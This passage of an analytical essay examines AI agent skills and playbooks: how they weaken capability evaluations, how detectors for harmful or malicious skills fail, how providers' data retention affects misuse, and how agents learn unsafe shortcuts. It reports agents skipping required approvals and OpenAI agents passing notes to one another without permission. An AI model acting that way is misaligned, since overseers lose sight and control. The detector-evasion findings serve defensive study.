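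Anthropic attributed the low quality to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. The teams also had "significant operational issues", some of which came from the products and tools around the model.

A playbook might help with the second problem more than the first. In the experiments by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, skills almost eliminated failures in setting up the computing environment but barely reduced logic errors. If the same were true for expert teams, playbooks would make them faster still but leave most of the failures of judgment. The CB-2 decision rests mainly on those failures, so playbooks would weaken it less than they would weaken a decision based on clumsy tool use.

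Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2. But he wanted to know what score would have put it above the threshold, and he doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first complaint seems fair, because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring only if someone has decided in advance whether 5 would be alarming.

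People who seek this kind of help may also have more training than the novice in CB-1. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A trial with untrained people would show little about how much a model helps trained users.

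### Are the benchmarks themselves at fault?

Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge offers little protection, and that companies are wrong to assume it will stop a novice when they assess their models. They also think these assessments use "inadequate benchmarks", and that the two faults may create "a false sense of security".

Brent and McKelvey propose benchmarks that break a project down into the elements it needs to succeed and test whether a model can guide a user through each one. Developers could then use the results to train future models to be safer. Brent and McKelvey accept that better benchmarks may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

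Some current tests are already closer to practical work than an ordinary exam would be. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model that specializes in the life sciences, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to biological risk, and the other four are narrower research problems about proteins, viruses and bacteria. But a model can do well on eight separate tests without being able to guide a person through a whole project. Brent and McKelvey's benchmarks would measure that ability more directly.

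Their benchmarks would still measure guidance without measuring what a user can do with it. In the Cambridge trial, some novices with a workable plan for the cloning task still failed. A benchmark that gave the model full marks for such a plan would have overestimated what those people could do.

The criticism applies most clearly to a company that releases a model without safeguards on the grounds that its users would lack hands-on skill. It doesn't fit Anthropic's latest models very well, since the company already treats them as able to help a novice make a known weapon. It also doesn't settle the CB-2 question, because Brent and McKelvey tested whether models could describe known work accurately, while the Mythos 5.2 exercise depended on whether the model could judge new work.

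### A small model with a playbook

SkillsBench, the benchmark by Li, Chen and colleagues, illustrates how much a test can miss when it leaves out playbooks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 27.7% of the time with human-written skills, while Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same company, passed 22.0% of the time without them.

Suppose an evaluator had used this benchmark as a safety test and required stronger safeguards for any model that passed at least 25% of the time. Opus alone would have scored three points below the threshold, and the smaller Haiku presumably would also have scored below it. But Haiku would have crossed the threshold with the skills, so an evaluator who tested the models only without them would have cleared a model that needed stronger safeguards once someone wrote the instructions down.

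The order of the two models isn't very secure. A lead of 5.7 points on 84 tasks amounts to fewer than five tasks, so a different selection might have reversed it. The size of the gap between a bare model and an equipped one is better established, because curated skills raised the average pass rate across all seven combinations of model and harness by 16.3 points. An evaluator who wanted to allow for an average gain would have to lower the limit for bare models to

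*25 − 16.3 = 8.7%*

That correction would be far too small in healthcare and too large in software engineering, where skills helped much less.

The example is limited evidence about dangerous work, because the tasks were harmless and people wrote the skills. Both models also date from late 2025 and are well behind today's best. The comparison shows only that a model's score by itself can be a poor guide to what people can do with it later. It doesn't suggest that small models have caught up with large ones, since Opus would also have done better with the skills.

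### Tests have dates, and playbooks accumulate

A capability evaluation records what a model could do on a certain date with the tools and instructions it had then. The model may then stay the same for months while people and agents keep writing playbooks. If some of those playbooks work, the model can do more than the evaluation showed.

AI companies have recognized a version of this problem. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes the rule then in force for when a model needed new tests. One trigger was a large improvement in the model, and the other was "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods having accumulated". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, which a good playbook does.

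People now publish skills so quickly that many new ones can appear within six months, though evaluators have no measure of how many of them work.

Google makes a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better. A better playbook for an unchanged model wouldn't meet that condition. Google might still notice the playbook's effects, because it monitors models after release and may test more often if progress is reducing its safety margin. It also concedes that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative. Anthropic can also revise its assessment of a model between releases, and it refined its approach to such updates in May 2026.

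Safeguards can also drift after a system card is published, so the card can go out of date within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts. Most models gave steady results over the month to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. The tests measure refusals, so they don't show whether any model became more capable.

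The snapshot problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. If new playbooks make a closed model more dangerous, its provider can tighten the safeguards for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do anything about the copies people already have. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, is open-weight, and future benchmarks will come too late to affect its release.

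A stronger model could widen this gap. If a closed model with strict safeguards solves a difficult kind of software problem for a legitimate customer and writes a playbook about it, the customer can give the playbook to any other model, which the closed model's safeguards don't cover. The other model could be a weaker open-weight one that was well below every threshold when its developer tested it.

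Playbooks of this kind might also make later releases look safer than they are. Google decides whether a release is acceptable partly by considering whether similarly capable models with weak safeguards are already public. If they are, its own model probably adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release. But if playbooks kept raising what open models can do, every company could conclude that its next release adds little risk, even as the total risk grew.

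### Three replies

One reply is that evaluators already test more than the bare model. Google tries to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for testing. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the model was given to experts, who know more than they could write in a playbook. Results from a team like that probably cover most of what a playbook by the same people would add.

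The reply is weaker for tests with novices or with agents working alone. A harness gives an agent tools, but not knowledge of which methods worked in earlier attempts. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but acknowledged that it could not predict with confidence how large a safety margin its tests provided.

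None of the three companies seems to have published a biological or cyber evaluation in which the model had a library of playbooks from earlier successful runs. The closest public work comes from outside these companies. The benchmark proposed in *SkillBuffBench* varies an agent's skills and memories but isn't tied to any company's thresholds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested models with harmful skills installed but didn't test whether the resulting plans would work.

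A second reply is that playbooks transfer unreliably. The customer-service experiments by Lin, Sun and Zhang are good evidence for this, and a playbook from a strong model could easily make a weak model perform worse. This is a good reason not to add a fixed number of points to every model's score.

The unreliable transfer of playbooks is less reassuring about a determined person, who can try many and keep one that works, much as SkillGen does, instead of relying on an average one. This works only where success is quick and easy to recognize, as it often is in software but not in biology, so unreliable transfer protects better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks.

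The third reply is that instructions don't give anyone physical skill. In the Cambridge trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, very few novices completed the core laboratory tasks even with AI, and a playbook would not have given them the manual skill they lacked. This is the strongest of the three replies for novices attempting biological work, but it doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which an agent can carry out without any laboratory work. It also matters little for trained scientists like those Anthropic blocked, who already have the laboratory skills. They may still lack the judgment of a leading specialist, which is the only shortage that Anthropic's CB-2 decisions still depend on.

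## Can harmful playbooks be filtered out?

Registries are too large for anyone to read every skill, so removing the harmful ones requires an automatic filter. Filters can catch many skills that advertise a prohibited use. They do much worse when the harm depends on who uses a skill, or on which other skills the agent has.

### What a filter can examine

The simplest filter checks only a skill's name and description. It can scan a whole registry quickly, and it will flag a skill that its author presents as a tool for scams. But the author chooses the description, and the filter doesn't check the skill's instructions.

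A filter that reads the full SKILL.md can check the procedure but not the programs that come with it. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *SkillScreen* and found that several of the attacks it missed had left no trace in the text.

A filter can read the bundled code too, though some behavior appears only when a program runs. Agents also improvise commands that aren't in the playbook. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, had an agent follow the instructions in 39 skills and recorded 144 commands. Only two of the commands appeared word for word in the skills' text, and about a third had a type of effect that none of the code examples in the text would have had.

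The remaining option is to run the skill in an isolated environment and watch what it does. This is slower, and it reveals only what happens on the tasks the tester tries. It works best for malicious skills, because a tester can plant fake passwords and check for attempts to steal them. A fair test of a fraud skill would require someone to defraud, and a skill that explains physical work may do nothing on a computer.

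### How accurate was the HarmfulSkillBench classifier?

To count harmful skills, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used the kind of filter that takes the fewest resources. A language model scored each skill three times, from 0 to 1 in each category of harm, and a skill counted as harmful if its average score in any category was above 0.60.

To choose that cutoff, two people labeled 500 skills after reading the whole SKILL.md file. They agreed on 93.2% of them and settled the rest by discussion, so even careful readers initially disagreed about one skill in 15. The researchers then calculated the classifier's precision (the share of flagged skills that were harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful skills that it flagged):

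| Cutoff | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

The classifier flagged 4,858 skills. If the precision of 0.74 held for all of them,

*4,858 × 0.74 ≈ 3,600*

would be harmful and about 1,260 would not. A registry that deleted everything on the list would delete those 1,260 as well.

Raising the cutoff to 0.90 would avoid most of these mistakes but miss most of the harmful skills. By the same calculation, the two registries held about 3,900 harmful skills. The stricter filter would remove roughly 1,100 of them, along with 135 harmless skills, and leave about 2,800 harmful ones in place.

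This arithmetic is only illustrative, because the 500 labeled skills were not a random sample. The researchers took 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores between 0.50 and 1.00, and scores in a real registry won't be spread so evenly. The published rates imply that only about two in five skills scoring between 0.60 and 0.65 were harmful, compared with 48 of the 50 scoring above 0.95. If most of the 4,858 skills scored just above the cutoff, the list contains many more than 1,260 mistakes.

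The recall figures are even less certain. Nobody labeled any skills that scored below 0.50, so recall at that cutoff is perfect by construction. About 93,600 skills scored below the 0.60 cutoff. If 1% of those were harmful, the classifier missed more than 900.

A filter that read the whole file might do better, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. They tried two simpler programs that compared a skill's wording with the usage policies. On the labeled sample, these did no better than calling every skill harmful.

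### Tests of detectors for malicious skills

Researchers have much more thoroughly tested filters for *malicious* skills, which attack the person who installs them. Huang, Quan and colleagues trained SkillScreen, a small language model, on part of MaliciousSkillBench, a collection of labeled skills. They used 9,740 skills from eleven sources in all.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines a skill's whole folder. The system uses fixed rules to find sensitive operations, such as reading passwords or contacting a website. A small language model then infers the skill's purpose from SKILL.md and judges whether that purpose explains the operations.

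In November, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, compared six existing detectors, including four that public registries use. Their test set had 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. The table gives error rates from all three studies:

| Detector | Test skills | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
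| SkillScreen | New kinds of attack | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| SkillScreen | New sources | 2.7% | 36.0% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench (mostly artificial) | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench (mostly artificial) | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | Skills from public registries | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Best of the six | Seven datasets | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Seven datasets | 92.6% | 0% |

Error rates depend heavily on where the test skills come from. SkillScreen performed well on unfamiliar attacks but flagged more than a third of the harmless skills from unfamiliar sources. In tests by Ou and colleagues, one rule-based scanner caught 86.7% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench but only 15.9% of those from public registries.

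Researchers also disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues reread the 157 registry skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed on only 95 and classed 34 of the others as harmless. SkillLite's tests used the original labels, so some of the roughly 41 skills it failed to flag may not be malicious.

A detector can also give different verdicts on the same skill. When Yang, Ying and colleagues ran the detectors three times on one set of real-world skills, two of the detectors changed their verdict on more than half of the skills. Many false alarms came from ordinary operations. For example, a detector flagged a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key.

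Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when malicious skills are rare. When SkillScreen is set to catch 99% of attacks, it flags about 21% of harmless skills. In a registry of 100,000 skills, 1,000 of them malicious, it would catch 990 malicious skills but also flag about 20,800 harmless ones, so only 4.5% of its warnings would be correct. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using it to choose which skills people should review. One of ClawHub's detectors already warns against installing 45.8% of the registry's skills.

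Outside testers have also found commercial skill scanners unreliable, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution*.

### Why these error rates don't carry over

None of these studies measured how well a detector finds *harmful* skills, whose victims are people other than the user. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyande, 2026) excludes offensive and dual-use skills unless they attack the user or the agent. Yang, Ying and colleagues counted policy objections to a skill's content as false alarms, so a detector with a perfect score in their study would let through a well-made skill for defrauding strangers.

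The methods may not carry over either. A mismatch between a skill's description and its behavior is a good clue that the skill is malicious. When Ou and colleagues removed the step in SkillLite that infers a skill's purpose, the share of attacks it missed on SkillTrustBench rose from 3.9% to 70.8%. But a harmful skill behaves as described, so there may be no mismatch. A lightweight filter can catch the skill from its description if its author is open about the purpose, but SkillLite's method offers little help if the author presents it as ordinary automation.

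### The same procedure for defenders and attackers

The cyberattack category in HarmfulSkillBench covers finding and exploiting weaknesses "without authorization of the system owner". A skill's text can't show whether the owner has agreed, so a filter can't tell a hired security tester's skill from a criminal's. Parts of the privacy and surveillance categories also depend on someone's consent.

Playbooks distilled from agents' runs make this problem worse. A playbook from an authorized security test would lose the client's name and the terms of the agreement, just as the support-ticket playbook lost Dana's name. The reusable version therefore usually won't show that the work was legitimate, even if the original record did.

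Filters already have trouble with defenders' tools. One of SkillScreen's test sources contained 455 harmless skills that describe security tools, and the model flagged between 17% and 30% of them, depending on the training run. GPT-5.5, without special training, flagged only 1.1% of them but missed more than half of the malicious skills in that test.

Blocking every doubtful playbook would deprive defenders of a lot of useful material, while skilled attackers could write their own. Allowing them all would help less skilled attackers, who gain the most from a clear procedure. Interpreting the text better can't remove this tradeoff if attackers and defenders would use the same text.

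### Harmless skills that become harmful together

A sales team might install one skill that finds people's contact details and another that writes personalized emails. A scammer could use the same two, and a filter that checks one skill at a time would have no basis for blocking either.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler version of this problem in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They labeled 1,520 ClawHub skills by what each lets an agent do, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and listed ten combinations of these abilities that a cautious user would forbid. Of the skills, 651 contained none of these combinations, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills contained at least one.

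Most of the warnings were false. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand, with help from two language models, and estimated that 18.2% of all the warnings pointed to a real risk (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The share of risky pairs can't be calculated directly from this figure, because a pair can set off several warnings. With a further assumption, their best estimate is that about 4% of pairs are risky.

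A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Given such a pair and a direct request to download and run an unsafe program, Claude Haiku 4.5 took at least the first step in all 39 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The model mattered much more than the combination of skills.

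These combinations concern what an agent can do, and many mainly endanger its own user. The study didn't test whether several harmless playbooks can together supply the know-how for a crime, a question that matters more for the spread of expertise.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how skills can also affect one another when an agent carries the output of one into the next. For example, a reassuring result from a security-review skill can lead the agent to treat a later, risky change as approved. The danger comes from the order in which the agent uses the skills, so it isn't in any of the files.

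A registry can't check every combination in advance. ClawHub's 85,000 skills form about 3.6 billion pairs, before counting groups of three. Checking the skills one person has installed is much easier, since 20 skills form only 190 pairs. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in less than a millisecond, but it covers only their ten combinations and would presumably give many false warnings.

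### Judging the use and the user

If people can't tell from a skill's text whether it is harmful, they can look at how it is used instead. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for this purpose, compare the problem to banking, where a bank checks a new customer's identity and also monitors transfers after the account opens. They argue that a registry's scan is like the identity check, and that something should also examine each action an agent is about to take. The same action might be acceptable at a two-person startup but forbidden at a bank.

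One test used 53 skills that ClawHub had cleared but that described actions the company's software never lets an agent take unattended. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and the software blocked it every time. This was a small test of the company's own product with one agent.

Their software also enforces rules set by the operator. When a skill is harmful, the operator is the wrongdoer and won't install a control that blocks their own fraud. Someone else has to apply the rules to stop harmful use, such as the company that runs the model. That company can see whether an account is trying the same approach on one target after another, which would look suspicious even if each step came from a respectable security manual. It could also ask a professional tester for proof of authorization.

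The objection is that this requires more surveillance. A bank sees payments, but a company that monitors an agent may see private messages, medical records and unreleased source code. Security testers often owe their clients confidentiality. Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite to run on a user's own computer partly because sending code to an outside service for checking can expose it. Criminals are probably a small minority of users, so monitoring would also produce false accusations. A company can't observe people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so mostly other users would lose privacy.

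Closer checks are easier to justify where the possible harm is severe and there are few cases. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recommend identity checks for publishers and expert review before a registry lists skills in its most sensitive categories, including weapons and election interference. Their classifier flagged few enough skills in those two categories for specialists to read in full. It flagged far more skills for cyberattacks. Reviewing those carefully would take much longer, and the reviewers still wouldn't know who was going to use them.

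## What should providers keep, delete or restrict?

A company that runs a model can often detect misuse only by comparing many requests, so it has to keep them for a while. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

The same logs also contain know-how, because they record complete trajectories, including successful ones, that a model can distill into playbooks. An insider could leak the logs, as a former affiliate leaked the Conti manual. A court could order the company to hand them over, or the company could train a model on them. Deleting logs quickly reduces these risks and protects customers' privacy, but it also makes misuse harder to detect.

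### What the published terms say

The table shows how long Anthropic and OpenAI kept business customers' data in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Type of data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Content that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores | Longer than 30 days if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
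| Zero-retention contracts | By agreement, but not for Fable or Mythos without special permission | With approval, though OpenAI can exclude models for a particular customer |
| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded skills | Standard retention, even for customers with zero-retention contracts | Until the temporary environment that runs them expires |

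Google keeps prompts and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud logs everything for up to 30 days when customers use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For most of Google's own models, it logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days. The companies explain why they keep logs, but not why they keep them for these lengths of time.

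Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Some other data lasts much longer than 30 days. For organizations that use Anthropic's compliance tools, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines are kept for six years by default. Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agree to storage for up to five years.

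Providers keep flagged content long after they delete most harmless content. It helps them recognize repeat offenders, but a thief would also search it for dangerous procedures. Much of it is presumably refusals and false alarms, which contain little know-how.

### Notes that outlast the logs

Agents increasingly keep what they learn in a separate store. In May 2026, Anthropic launched dreaming, a feature that its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a way for agents to improve by finding patterns in past sessions. A "dream" reads an agent's existing notes and up to 100 transcripts, then writes a new set of notes. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the customer can review and discard the new notes. The feature never deletes the original transcripts, and deleting them later would not remove the lessons the agent had already drawn from them.

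Deleting the notes can also be harder than it looks. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat program Slack, saves notes about the channels it works in. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explains that when someone tells Claude to forget an entry, Claude stops reading it, but earlier versions remain in storage until the customer deletes the data for the whole channel or workspace. Deleting a public channel leaves behind any notes Claude has shared with the rest of the workspace.

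Retention rules mostly exist to protect personal and confidential data, and a playbook often contains very little of either. If the company in the support-ticket example deleted Dana's ticket after 30 days, it would lose her name and the name of the budget folder but keep the five-line procedure. The company wants that result for a support playbook, but if the procedure were dangerous, the same deletion would leave the harmful part in place.

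Some playbooks carry over details from the original runs, as some of *MUSE-Autoskill*'s did. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating a skill library as data derived from trajectories, and as equally sensitive, rather than as ordinary software settings.

Agents may also create such records without being asked. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had shared written findings with one another without permission.

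### Unsafe shortcuts that become skills

An agent that has done something unsafe may save the procedure and repeat it later in response to a harmless request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* calls this "skill misevolution". Suppose someone persuades the support agent to add people to finance-staff without M. Okafor's approval. The ticket closes quickly, so the agent saves the shortcut as its standard procedure. Weeks later, another employee makes an ordinary request, and the agent skips the approval again.

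The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods on 25 series of tasks. In each series, an agent attempted nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, updating its skills along the way. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). Agents that saved no skills did almost no harm in the new session.

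When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In two combinations they examined more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The 16.0% rate with no malicious tasks is oddly high compared with the 1.5% average.

Unsafe skills were often also useful. In 12 of the 15 combinations that did harm, the agent completed more of its new tasks than it did without skills. A company that judged its skill library only by task completion would probably keep those skills.

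All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and half of the tasks they learned from were malicious, a far larger share than most agents will encounter. The experiment shows that unsafe procedures can survive in skills, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Skills that looked safer than their sources

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at a Tencent security laboratory tested whether a safety check that recognizes a harmful trajectory also recognizes the skill drawn from it. They planted a harmful step in 65 trajectories and gave them to two skill-writing systems. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the trajectories but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that one of the systems, SkillX, drew from them.

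Some of this drop may have occurred because SkillX produced about four skills per trajectory, and some of them may not have contained the harmful step. If only one in four did, even a perfect judge would have flagged only about 25%. The other system, Anything2Skill, produced about one skill for each trajectory it used, and the share flagged still fell from 100% to 44.4%. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the SkillX figures suggest.

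Ying and colleagues also deleted the trajectories to see whether the harm would stop. On ten of 25 test tasks, SkillX had selected a skill that the researchers' checks counted as harmful. After the deletion, it did so on eight, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. Nobody had removed the skills, so the small fall was probably chance. The exact figure matters little, because a skill stored separately from the trajectories remains until someone deletes it.

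The study used one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and measured which skills the system selected. No agent carried out a harmful action on a live service. The researchers planted the harmful records themselves, so the results are little evidence of how common such records are.

### A dispute over an unpublished discovery

People also worry about know-how that is valuable but not dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents searching DNA databases had discovered an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

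Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

Neither account shows that the finding passed from the Copenhagen team's conversations to Anthropic's agents, and two groups can make the same discovery independently. But outside scientists can't check Anthropic's assurances, because the company holds the records of who had access to what. Deleting those records early would protect unpublished work from later misuse, but it would also destroy the evidence that could settle such a dispute.

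More unpublished methods are likely to end up in playbooks. HLTH (2026) reported that Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, lets scientists save their workflows as reusable skills. The data can stay on a laboratory's own computers, which should ease some of the concern.

### Keeping less, or keeping it elsewhere

The simplest option is to delete logs sooner. Businesses with confidential data have pushed for this, and OpenAI has supported them. But in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable and Mythos, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. The extortionist who used Claude Code was active for about a month, so a provider that deleted everything immediately would have had little chance of seeing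 the whole pattern.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the content, or holds the keys to it, while automated systems look for patterns across requests. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but doesn't see the content. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design it, and a group representing the largest US banks was also involved.

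Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a retreat after pushback from businesses, but it was only a partial one. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary exception for eligible customers that covered Fable but not Mythos.

Both systems can move stored know-how from the provider to its customers. A thief would then have to break into many companies instead of one, although some would be easier targets. The systems also change who investigates. Anthropic's warnings go to the customer, which works well when the culprit is an employee or someone with a stolen password, but not when the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI receives a warning too, but it doesn't get the content, so it may struggle to tell a security test from an attack.

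Deleting everything would also harm defenders, who learn from records of past attacks. In *SkillAtlas*, Tian, Duan and colleagues (2026) turned private security reports into a public library of 3,014 attack cases, which they reviewed and redacted before publication. Labels based on the trajectories raised the accuracy of a filter that checks skills before they run, though only to 77%. A provider that kept no trajectories could not contribute to such a library.

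### Reviewing a procedure before an agent saves it

Another option is to let agents learn from their work but check what they write before it becomes permanent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* proposes a system that checks each skill when an agent writes it and again when an agent retrieves it. The table shows how several approaches performed in the new session, averaged over two skill-writing methods on one agent:

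| Approach | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Selecting skills for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| The proposed system | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| A version that protects useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The proposed system did the least harm, but it also made the agent less useful. It allowed harm in only one fewer task out of 150 than SecureClaw, and the agent completed far more of its work with SecureClaw. The strongest argument for the proposed system is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills in only 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. Even selecting skills purely for usefulness removed more than half of the harm, so ordinary quality control may be more valuable than it seems.

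Harmful skills are hard to detect from the finished skill alone. In the Tencent study, the automatic review blocked 9.2% of the harmful skills from SkillX. Its judge flagged 10.0% of a sample when it saw each skill's name and documentation along with its content, and 36.7% when it saw only the content. It did best with the original trajectories, which suggests that providers should finish the review before deleting those logs.

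A provider needs a way to trace a playbook to the runs it came from. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping that link, so that removing a bad record triggers a review of every skill drawn from it. Anthropic already offers part of this. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which session a memory came from and lets customers restore an earlier version. The link also leads back to the original user, which creates a privacy risk. A provider could reduce that risk by keeping an anonymous session number after deleting the conversation.

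Review takes time, and a cautious reviewer will discard useful procedures. Review is easiest to justify for playbooks that many people will use or that cover areas where a mistake could cause severe harm.

### Withholding some kinds of help

Providers can also stop a model from doing certain work, so that there is no successful run to copy. Fable's safeguards can block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* quotes Anthropic as saying this happens in under 5% of sessions.

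That average is of little use to a virologist, whose questions may nearly all fall into a blocked category. Forkast reported that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it sent questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quoted a complaint about Fable 5's limits on AI work related to Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false alarms.

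The way a company withholds help also matters, because a hidden restriction can spoil researchers' results without their knowledge, while a published one lets them plan around it. Fortune (2026) reported that open-source researchers and AI safety experts both objected to limits in Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

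A narrower rule, which none of these companies seems to have adopted, would let an agent do sensitive work but not write a reusable procedure afterwards. This would keep the model more useful to legitimate users than a broader rule would. It would work only while the provider controlled the trajectory, since a customer with a copy of it could ask another model to write the playbook.

### Access for vetted users

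Vetting is meant to reduce the harm that withholding does to defenders and researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. By June, according to Forrester, Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers could use Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported similar limits for Mythos 5.1.

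Partners can look for weaknesses before attackers with comparable models do. The financial technology company FIS, for example, tested Anthropic's models against its own systems through Glasswing. A provider that knows its users can also interpret their logs better, because it has already confirmed which of them do security work.

The program can shut out a small software company or an independent researcher with just as good a reason to use the model as those admitted, but no relationship with Anthropic and no staff to handle an application. The provider also decides who counts as a defender, and applicants have to reveal information about themselves and their work.

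Vetting a user doesn't guarantee good conduct later. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September, for example, had the kind of training an access program would look for. Providers still need to monitor vetted users, so Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses when its customers use Claude models within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

These programs control access to a model but not to the playbooks it writes, which a partner could pass to someone using an unrestricted model. Contracts could require partners to keep these playbooks confidential and get approval before sharing them. Anthropic would have no technical way to recall a shared copy.
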